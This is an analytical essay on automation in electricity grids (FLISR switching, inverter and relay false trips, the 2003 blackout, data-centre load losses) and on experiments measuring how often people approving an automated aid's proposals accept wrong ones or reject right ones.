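NSTAR, which served about 1.1 million customers in Massachusetts, used three of the arrangements in turn. At first, operators worked out the switching sequence and controlled the switches remotely. Later, a computer simulation produced the sequence, and an operator had to validate it before any switch moved. Finally, the software carried out the sequence without operator approval.

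NSTAR had about 166 "auto restoration loops", groups of feeders that can back each other up. It tested them all in the second mode and moved them all to the third in 2013. An approval period like this is a form of staged release. Each time an operator rejects or corrects a plan, the utility learns of a case where the software might have switched wrongly, which it can't learn from a laboratory test. The U.S. Department of Energy does not report how many plans NSTAR's operators rejected, or how many rejections the company would have considered too many.

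The department also notes that NSTAR's dispatchers, using radio-controlled switches, could usually restore as many customers as possible in under five minutes. If so, human approval need not take "five minutes or more", and a utility with quick dispatchers could have kept the approval step and still gained most of the recorded benefit.

CenterPoint also planned to stop requiring operator validation, but it first wanted more experience with its field devices and central software, and it meant to start full automation on a few substations and feeders. The other companies planned to extend their automated systems to more feeders, and none of the companies planned to return to operator approval.

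### Who counts the wrong switching?

The department counted the customers whom FLISR helped, but not how often FLISR isolated a healthy section, re-energised a damaged one or failed to act when it should have. A comparison that measures only speed will favour the faster system, even if it makes more mistakes. Some mistakes would lower the measured benefit by leaving customers without power, but a line that was briefly live on the ground would not appear in the figures.

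The utilities did describe problems that could lead to errors. NSTAR found gaps in radio coverage at several switch locations. Dead batteries were among the most common maintenance problems. Southern Company found that its vendors' two or three standard feeder templates did not fit its network and ended up using 20. Software with the wrong template could send commands that fit the template but not the actual feeder.

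Before Pepco Holdings' software transferred customers to a neighbouring feeder, it used the loads from before the fault to check that the extra demand wouldn't overload that feeder. Georgia Power built a simulator to test its vendors' software without field trials. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how often the finished systems went wrong.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the United States and Canada, collects systematic counts of wrong automatic actions on the high-voltage grid and investigates the larger incidents. It does not oversee local distribution, where FLISR operates.

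### The Blue Cut Fire: tripping in ten milliseconds

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in the Cajon Pass in southern California reached an important group of transmission lines. Smoke and hot gas can conduct electricity between wires, and the fire caused 15 short circuits that day. Protection relays cleared them all normally. But at 11:45, after a fault that lasted about four hundredths of a second, solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 MW, even though the short circuit had not cut off any of them. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced the loss to the plants' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current.

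Around 700 MW of solar power tripped because the inverters misread the grid's frequency as too low. The American grid runs at 60 hertz, and the manufacturers had set these inverters to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz or below. The true frequency never dropped below 59.867 hertz, and the loss of solar power caused that dip.

An inverter has to estimate frequency from the shape and timing of the voltage wave. One cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz and 17.5 at 57, so a sudden disturbance that shifts the wave by less than a millisecond can look like a severe drop in frequency. A short circuit distorts the wave in this way. The inverters' 10-millisecond limit was shorter than a single cycle, so they could not check whether the reading persisted into the next one.

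About 450 MW more stopped because of a real voltage dip. The inverters were set to pause whenever the voltage went more than 10 per cent above or below normal. They stayed connected but took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on a current limit for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

The 57-hertz setting came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard. The standard had a curve showing when a generator must stay connected, and many manufacturers believed that a generator outside the curve had to trip at once. NERC meant that the generator was allowed to trip if its equipment needed protection, and recommended rewriting the standard to make this clear.

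The manufacturers also recommended that the inverters wait before tripping on frequency, so that the distorted part of the wave could pass. This delay has very little downside, because the heavy rotating machines in a large grid's power stations take time to slow down, and the frequency can't fall to 57 hertz in a few milliseconds. Waiting a few more cycles would therefore have separated the false signal from a real one without the need to ask an operator.

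Once the grid companies knew what to look for, they found ten more solar losses between that August and the following May, including three later the same day. They might easily have missed others, because their monitoring system sampled the plants' output only about every four seconds. In October 2017 another wildfire led to the incident described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).

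Solar and wind plants continued to drop out after that. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the reliability organisation for the western grid, covers four incidents between March and June 2024. The largest cut solar and wind output by 1,046 MW, and in all four the relays had cleared the original fault properly. A delay on the frequency setting removes one cause of false tripping, but an inverter has many other settings.

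### August 2003: a relay too quick and a control room unaware

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It involved both a false automatic action and a failure of the tools that operators needed to prevent the blackout.

The joint US–Canadian task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14 and gave no warning that it had failed. The operators' screens showed no new alarms, and for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised why. The company's computer staff restarted the crashed servers but did not tell the operators.

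Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the utility's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and short-circuited, and relays correctly disconnected them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and a dispatcher could have reduced that load. Callers from neighbouring control rooms reported signs of trouble, but the operators still took the lack of alarms on their screens as evidence that their own grid was in order. This was a large-scale omission error, a kind of mistake that psychologists have also produced in experiments.

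At 16:05:57 a relay opened another major line, Sammis–Star, although there was no short circuit on it. The relay was of a type that divides the voltage by the current to get an impedance, measured in ohms:

Z = V / I

A short circuit sharply lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low impedance normally means a fault, and its value shows roughly how far away the fault is. Engineers often give a relay that measures impedance an outer zone that reaches beyond its own line. For a fault in that zone, the relay waits about a second and trips only if the relay nearer the fault has failed to trip.

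An overload can produce the same low reading. Suppose a line normally operates at 200,000 volts to earth and carries 1,000 amperes, an impedance of 200 ohms. If other lines fail and its current triples while its voltage sags to 180,000 volts, the impedance drops to 60 ohms. A relay whose outer zone is set to trip below 65 ohms will then disconnect the overloaded but intact line just when the grid most needs it. Something like this happened on Sammis–Star. More lines then overloaded and tripped, some on the same kind of relay setting, and the collapse was essentially over within about seven minutes.

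NERC later required utilities to set these relays so that a line can carry well above its emergency rating, typically 150 per cent of it, without tripping. This gives dispatchers more time to correct an overload before a relay disconnects the line. That is reasonable because wires take minutes to overheat, but it depends on the dispatcher being able to see the overload.

In Ohio, about an hour passed between the first line's failure and the Sammis–Star trip. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that trip could have stopped the cascade. An hour is ample for diagnosis by the standards of the time-reliability curve. The operators had the time and authority to act, but they lacked a working fault signal. A rule requiring the AI to wait for human approval could have helped in that control room only if the AI had alerted the operators to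 the faults their own software failed to report.

Control-room software still fails. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 significant failures in 2024 of the systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid. In 27 of them, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its equipment. One utility lost both abilities after it replaced a failed satellite clock and configured the time signal incorrectly. In other cases, expired software licences cut the link between control centres. Failures lasted an average of 77 minutes over the five years to 2024. None in 2024 led to a loss of power, lines or generation, and NERC puts the systems' availability at 99.992 per cent. In Ohio, though, the system failed during the hour when operators needed it.

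### Data centres that leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, and roughly 1,500 MW of demand disappeared within 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, all of the lost demand was from data centres, and the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them.

A data centre protects its computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over as soon as the grid voltage drops. Many of these run on batteries and return the computers to grid power moments after the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone usually has to switch the computers back by hand.

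Some data centres also count voltage dips. If a set number occur within a set time, typically three within a minute, the site switches to its backup supply and stays there until a person reconnects it. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach.

The line's own automatic rule made its breakers reclose up to three times at each end. The damage was permanent, so each attempt fed the short circuit again, and the two ends mostly reclosed at different times. This caused six dips of 42 to 66 milliseconds each, in which the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. The counters reached their limit, and about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

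With less demand, the frequency and voltage rose. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. The frequency took about four minutes to settle, and no serious harm followed.

No component was obviously faulty. The relays cleared each short circuit properly, the reclosing rule did what its engineers intended, and the data centres kept their computers running. Each system would have worked when tested alone. The sites disconnected because the reclosing rule repeated the disturbance and another rule counted the repetitions. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that nobody had coordinated the two schemes and that data-centre companies then copied the same designs across campuses. The identical settings explain why so many sites disconnected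 at once.

Savalia also explains why the threshold was so low. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing its computers costs a great deal, so the owner has good reason to accept many needless transfers to avoid one missed fault. But the grid operator and power stations have to absorb the change in demand from those transfers, so the best threshold for each building could still be bad for the region.

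The incidents have grown larger. In February 2025 a similar event removed about 1,500 MW from the same area, and American Public Power Association (2026) reports two losses above 1,000 MW across NERC's territory that year. On 22 July 2026, another line in northern Virginia failed mechanically. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published by the grid operator PJM, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused others using 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent of PJM's demand at that moment and the largest event of this kind PJM has had.

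The second wave followed the same pattern as the Iberian blackout, where generators tripped on high voltage and so raised it further, but this time the escalation stopped. PJM's operators could deal only with the aftermath. They cut generation and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30.

NERC's trustees noted in April 2026 that planning studies had failed to predict these losses, according to the minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). They approved an alert telling grid companies to improve their models and protection. In September, PJM went further and proposed making data centres stay connected through any disturbance that the grid's own relays clear normally (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026). As with the solar inverters, the remedy keeps the equipment automatic but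 makes it tolerate brief disturbances.

### How often do relays get it wrong?

Major incidents are a poor guide to how often automatic protection fails in ordinary service. NERC counts misoperations, cases in which a protection system trips when it shouldn't, fails to trip when it should, or trips too slowly. The usual measure is misoperations as a percentage of all protection operations, according to the *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. The counts below are from NERC, and the rates are calculated from them.

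| Year | Protection operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

In 2024 there was about one misoperation for every 18 operations. The rate ranged from a little over 4 per cent in Texas to 12 per cent in the north-east, where floods and repeated failures of the same equipment helped raise it. Regional rates for 2025 look similar. In the west, WECC reported 3.4 per cent for the third quarter and 4.3 per cent for the fourth. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, expected the Midwestern rate to stay near 6 per cent.

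One in 18 is less alarming than it sounds for equipment that nobody supervises in real time, because the rate leaves out most of what relays do. A relay measures its line continuously and nearly always does nothing, correctly, but this correct inaction does not count as an operation. The rate is closer to a measure of how often something goes wrong when protection acts. It can't be compared with a human error rate that counts every decision, including decisions to leave things alone.

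*NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips are by far the leading category of error. Engineers have good reasons to prefer them to missed faults, because an uncleared short circuit can destroy equipment or kill someone, while the grid can usually keep running after losing one healthy line.

The preference for tripping does more harm when the grid is already in trouble. Of the significant transmission incidents that NERC analysed, 34 of 60 involved a misoperation in 2024, and 46 of 70 did in 2023. These shares partly reflect how NERC selects incidents, because a fault that relays clear properly seldom becomes one. Still, a false trip during a disturbance removes a line when others are overloaded, as in Ohio.

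Automatic protection misoperates most often because of incorrect settings or failed relays. An incorrect setting is a human mistake, perhaps made years earlier, that the relay then applies at full speed. Even when no operator is involved, the outcome still depends on the judgement of the engineer who chose the settings, which have to cover situations the engineer may never have seen.

### Would an AI controller have done better?

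Automatic FLISR helps because it moves switches sooner. An AI controller that produced the same plan just as quickly would add nothing on a feeder where programmed logic already works. It might help when a storm damages several feeders at once and programmed logic cannot find a good plan, but the 266 operations do not show whether it would.

During the Blue Cut Fire, a learned controller would also have had only ten milliseconds of distorted voltage to analyze, which is little evidence for any method. Engineers could have trained it on recordings of distorted waves if they had known that these mattered. But they learned about the problem from the incident itself, so the training data would probably have lacked such examples.

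The August 2003 blackout makes a better case for AI, because the operators had an hour to act and needed a diagnosis. A program that compared line measurements with the calls from neighbouring utilities might have noticed that alarms should have been sounding. It would have needed a data source separate from the stalled alarm software, or it would have been as uninformed as the operators.

The data centres suggest a risk that could be greater with AI. If one company sells the same trained model to hundreds of sites, those sites may all respond to a voltage dip in the same way at the same moment. Neither testing a single copy nor measuring the error rate at each site would reveal this.

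Fixed rules are also easier to diagnose and correct after a failure. Investigators traced most of the solar loss in 2016 to one line of settings, 57 hertz and 10 milliseconds, so the manufacturers knew what to change. An engineer who retrains a learned controller after a false trip has to test again whether it still trips when it should.

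## How often do operators follow an automated aid that is wrong?

Human approval stops an AI's false action only if the operator notices that the proposal is wrong. Operators need time to check a proposal, but they may not check it even when they have time. In laboratory versions of the task, between 5% and 75% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. People also reject good advice, which can lead them to miss a fault that the AI diagnosed correctly.

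### Why people check a reliable aid less

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, gives the most influential explanation, which traces the problem to attention. A dispatcher must divide limited attention among the AI's proposals, the phone, the field crews and the rest of the grid. Checking a proposal that turns out to be right has no visible result, while answering the phone gets something done. After enough correct proposals, the dispatcher's attention drifts to the other tasks, and the habit gets stronger because usually nothing goes wrong.

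If an AI is wrong once in 200 proposals and a proper check takes three minutes, a dispatcher will spend ten hours checking for each error found, and longer if the AI is more reliable. That time may be well spent if the error would have destroyed a transformer, but it will feel wasted until the error appears.

Workload matters because other tasks draw operators' attention away from monitoring the automation. In Parasuraman's earlier experiments, people caught an automated system's failures fairly well when monitoring it was their only job, but much less well when they also had manual tasks. This is a concern for grid control rooms, where the hardest decisions tend to come when operators are busiest. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that ordinary practice does not remove it.

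Complacency and automation bias overlap but are distinct. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, whereas automation bias shows in the decision itself. A dispatcher who accepts a switching plan without opening the current readings shows both. One who opens the readings, sees that they contradict the plan and accepts it anyway shows only automation bias. Requiring dispatchers to open the readings would therefore help only the first dispatcher.

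### Gauges that were always right

Most later work builds on an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated mission in which they tracked a target and responded to changes on gauges. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and indicated when and how to respond. All the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

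On a few occasions the computer failed to report a change. Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of these events, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. These were omission errors, like those of the Ohio operators in 2003 who took silent alarms to mean that all was well. On a few other occasions the computer gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, and the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

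The control group shows that almost anyone could spot the changes by looking at the gauges, so the students with the computer must have largely stopped looking, or stopped acting on what they saw. The percentages don't transfer to a control room. The students had little at stake and no professional training, which probably made them more careless than dispatchers would be. But they could check the computer with a glance, while a dispatcher may need several minutes.

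### An aid that was right 18 times and then wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task closer to control-room work. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor set off an alarm, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The student also controlled the affected system by hand during the repair and did two side tasks throughout.

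One group of students worked without an aid. The others had a program that gave a diagnosis. Some versions also listed the actions to take, or carried them out once the student confirmed. All the students had passed a test on diagnosing the faults on their own. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Checking usually meant opening two to four readings. For the most complicated faults, the student also had to operate a control and see how the system responded.

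The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly before giving its first wrong diagnosis. On those 18 faults, the students who used it ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with 91 per cent of the time for the group working without it, and they did it faster.

| Group (14 students each) | Ordered the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 (7%) |
| Aid gives a diagnosis | 6 (43%) |
| Aid gives a diagnosis and lists the actions | 7 (50%) |
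| Aid gives a diagnosis and acts once the student confirms | 5 (36%) |

All three aids were forms of human approval, and 18 of the 42 students who had one followed it when it was wrong. The differences between the three versions are too small to mean much with 14 people in each group.

Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review did find a difference. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One only reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, while the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved the pilots' decisions when the aid was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but the aid that recommended an action did more harm. A control room might therefore do better with an AI that gives a diagnosis and leaves switching decisions to the dispatcher, though the spacecraft experiment gives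 no support for this.

Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the readings contradicted it unambiguously. These 11 looked at each reading as briefly as they had on earlier faults, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues suspected "looking-but-not-seeing", in which a person performs a check without taking in the result.

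If this is right, a record that a dispatcher opened all the relevant screens before approving a plan is weak evidence that the dispatcher checked it properly. A utility that relies on such records to audit approvals would have counted 11 of the 18 mistakes as properly checked.

The experiment is still not an argument against using an aid. Students working alone misdiagnosed about 9 per cent of ordinary faults. With the aid, they made almost no mistakes when it was right and followed it 43 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, the students would make fewer wrong diagnoses with the aid than without it as long as the aid was wrong on fewer than about one fault in five:

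0.43 × q < 0.09, so q < 0.21

where q is the share of faults that the aid gets wrong. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and it assumes that people would keep trusting an aid that failed that often.

### What one earlier failure changes

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how the bias develops with use. They gave 88 new students the most automated version of the aid, which acted after confirmation. Some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end, and others saw 20. Half of each group had also seen the aid fail once at the beginning.

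| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure the student had seen | 6 of 22 followed it | 3 of 22 followed it |
| Student had already seen a failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail earlier made students much less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen a failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Those who had seen a failure also checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 per cent for the others.

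The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one had no clear effect. Fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, probably by chance, but a bias that grew with each success should have produced the opposite. In the first experiment, students checked slightly less over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening nearly all the essential ones. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than like growing carelessness. But all of this happened within hours, and an operator may work with the same AI for years without seeing it fail.

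Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students who had seen the failure kept checking more thoroughly even as their trust returned. They did not take significantly longer to deal with each fault than students who had not seen a failure. These findings do not show whether a utility could deliberately produce the same effect through training.

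This time the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not recall them correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow on their screen had been much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and still followed the aid. The sample is small, but it suggests that most people who approve a wrong proposal do so without taking in the evidence against it.

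Estimates from this one simulation vary widely. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with essentially the same task, where 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent did in the other. Because the rate varies so much between groups of similar students doing similar work, nobody can predict it for a particular control room from the literature.

### Advice at once or a second later

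An AI's speed may also affect how readily people follow it. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people watch the view from a simulated drone in poor light and decide whether each object on the ground was a target. They had 2.5 seconds to answer, and a coloured marker showed them an AI's opinion. One AI responded at once and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

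When the advice was correct, people were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 90 per cent with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent with the fast AI, about chance level, and to 61.1 per cent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the slow AI's delay gave people time to form their own impression first.

They also combined the individual answers into imaginary groups, weighting each answer based on the person's reaction time. Groups of eight were right 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI gave wrong advice, and every time when the slow AI did. The researchers' explanation is that adding people does little good if the same false cue misleads everyone at once, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out.

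This would matter in a grid control room, where a utility might ask two or three dispatchers to approve a risky plan. If all of them see the AI's recommendation before looking at the grid, they are not independent checks. But the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the effect, or even for its cause. The participants were not trained operators, and they never worked together. The faster AI was also less accurate, so the study can't separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy. The researchers also describe their method inconsistently. In one passage they write that the blocks of trials differed in the type of AI and that the light was always poor, and in another that the blocks alternated between low and high workload.

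The perfect score for groups of eight needs particular caution. Each person did about 150 trials with the slow AI, so only about 15 of those trials can have involved wrong advice. If eight people each had a 61 per cent chance of being right and voted independently, with ties broken by a coin toss, the majority would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, so independent errors alone cannot explain a perfect score. One possible explanation is that some participants answered before the slow AI's advice appeared, so it could not mislead them. If the weighting favoured fast answers, as such schemes often do, these people would have had the most influence.

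That explanation would support having the dispatcher commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would take time, though, and the dispatcher may not have enough of it when a fault leaves only a few minutes.

### Do professionals do better?

Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but less than one might hope. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

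| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. They also kept following an aid that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, which suggests that professionals may not notice quickly when an AI is unreliable. A radiologist has to judge an ambiguous picture without immediate feedback, while a grid dispatcher can often check the AI's diagnosis against a second meter. According to another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently.

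The suggestions in that experiment were simple categories. A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose, which might make wrong advice more persuasive. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested such a system with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In a randomly chosen share of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses.

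The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the assistant raised how often the correct one was among them from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time. That figure alone overstates automation bias, because when the assistant ran in the background, where doctors could not see it, they still made the same mistake as the assistant 38.8 per cent of the time.

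So the doctors would have made many of these mistakes anyway, because people also got wrong the cases that the AI got wrong. The displayed suggestion may account for the remaining 17 percentage points, although with so few doctors the difference could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors also lacked the reference works and other aids they would have in a real surgery.

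Experiments on automation bias need this kind of comparison, but few include it. In the spacecraft simulation, only one unaided student in 14 got the critical fault wrong, so nearly all the errors in the other groups can be attributed to the aid. A control room may be more like the surgery. If a defective sensor makes the AI locate a short circuit on the wrong section, a dispatcher who reads the same sensor may reach the same conclusion without any automation bias. The wrong switch opens either way, but in this case the dispatcher would need a second source of information, because reducing bias would not help.

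Results from real workplaces may also be less dramatic than those from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's content into their notes. The researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. However, they did not test what happened when the chatbot was wrong, and doctors who ignored it would have produced the same result.

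### Rejecting advice that is right

Operators can also trust an aid too little, and false alarms are a common reason. When faults are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a program checks a feeder 10,000 times in a month with ten faults. It detects 99 per cent of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks. The dispatcher receives about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. A dispatcher who dismissed every alarm would be right about ten times out of eleven but would miss every fault.

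In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton told participants that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of alarms were true, and most participants responded to roughly that share of them. This is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of them will miss about three-quarters of the real faults and still act on some false alarms.

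False alarms may do more damage to an operator's use of an aid than missed faults do. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) that misses mainly made people less willing to assume all was well when the aid gave no alarm. False alarms also had this effect, and made people less willing to act when an alarm sounded. Protection engineers' preference for false trips over missed faults is therefore poorly suited to systems that need human approval, because repeated false alarms might make a dispatcher less willing to approve an action, while a relay would respond as before.

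Frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined alerts that warn American air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar screens and had often begun to deal with the conflict before the alert sounded. Access to the underlying data seems to protect people from both following false alarms and ignoring true ones, because they can check the alert for themselves.

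The most direct evidence for grid control rooms is a small study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which shows under-reliance rather than automation bias. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested an early prototype called ACAT, a neural network that recommends remedies for the problems contingency analysis predicts. The only participant, a power-systems research engineer with a doctorate and control-room experience, worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid over three days, with and without ACAT's recommendations.

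He often disregarded the recommendations and relied on the operating manual and his own knowledge. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), a fuller account of the study, reports that in five scenarios his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. He had good reasons, since ACAT too often proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. ACAT also identified locations by number instead of by the substation names operators use, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it.

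In two scenarios, though, he solved the problem with less disruption to the grid when he had ACAT. The researchers score disruption by the changes an operator makes to generators, lines and other equipment, and in one scenario his score was half as high with ACAT. He took 15 minutes with it instead of 8 without it, partly because he ran more checks, and his trust in it stayed low. He had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so some of the improvement may have come from memory. In the other scenario, he had ACAT on his first attempt, and the improvement was smaller.

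A study of one engineer can't provide a rate, so it is useful mainly as a reminder that automation bias doesn't always occur. The engineer was an expert, the tool was new to him, and its advice looked wrong by the standards of his profession. Operators will probably be in a similar position during the first months of any AI in a control room. The students in the spacecraft simulation had an aid that was right every time until it failed, which is closer to how a mature product would look to its users. A control room could well go through both stages, with operators rejecting too much of the AI's advice at first and accepting too much later.

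Doctors have also left good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors may have rejected its advice or not known how to ask for it. Either way, putting doctors in charge of a model that outperformed them lost most of its benefit. The model is now old, and the potential loss is larger with stronger models.

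Military cases show how serious it can be to follow a system that is wrong or to act against one that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews tended to defer to the machine, with the US Navy's Aegis, whose crews relied more on their own judgement. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft that the system had wrongly identified as threats. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

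### What approval can be counted on to catch

The chance that an AI and the operator checking it both fail is the AI's error rate multiplied by the chance that the operator fails when the AI is already wrong. The operator's unaided error rate can be a poor estimate of that second figure. In the spacecraft experiment, students working unaided misdiagnosed the critical fault 7 per cent of the time, but students who had seen the AI's wrong answer followed it 43 per cent of the time. If an AI's diagnosis is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the 43 per cent figure gives a combined failure rate of 0.86 per cent. A safety engineer who treated the AI and the operator as independent safeguards, as in a chemical plant's layer of protection analysis, would use the 7 per cent figure and get 0.14 per cent, about a sixth of the true rate.

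The table below applies some of the observed rates to 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong.

| Share of wrong proposals that people accept | Where the rate comes from | Wrong actions per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | AI operation, with nobody checking | 20 |
| 75% | Highest rate in the spacecraft simulation | 15 |
| 43% | First experiment by Manzey and colleagues | 9 |
| 20% | Second experiment, students who had never seen a failure | 4 |
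| 5% | Second experiment, students who had seen a failure | 1 |

A utility without measurements from its own control room could reasonably assume that human approval will catch about half of an AI's wrong proposals, and fewer during a major disturbance. This is a rough estimate from experiments with students and doctors, not an established figure for dispatchers. Halving the number of false actions would still help, particularly where a single one could injure a repair crew, but it would not make an unreliable AI safe.

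Operators can also reject proposals when the AI is right. If they reject just 2 per cent of the 980 correct proposals, they hold up about 20 necessary actions, as many as the AI errors they were there to stop. Some of these rejections will do no harm because the operator will find another remedy in time, but others will lead to missed faults. An evaluation that counts only the errors operators catch will therefore make approval look better than it is.

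There is much less evidence on human veto. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation in which the aid acted by itself unless the user vetoed it. Users with the veto checked the aid's diagnoses for longer than users whose aid waited for them to act. The veto period had a fixed length, so they gained nothing by hurrying, whereas someone who has to press "accept" can finish sooner by skipping the check. The finding may not hold in a control room, where a dispatcher could spend the veto period on the phone.

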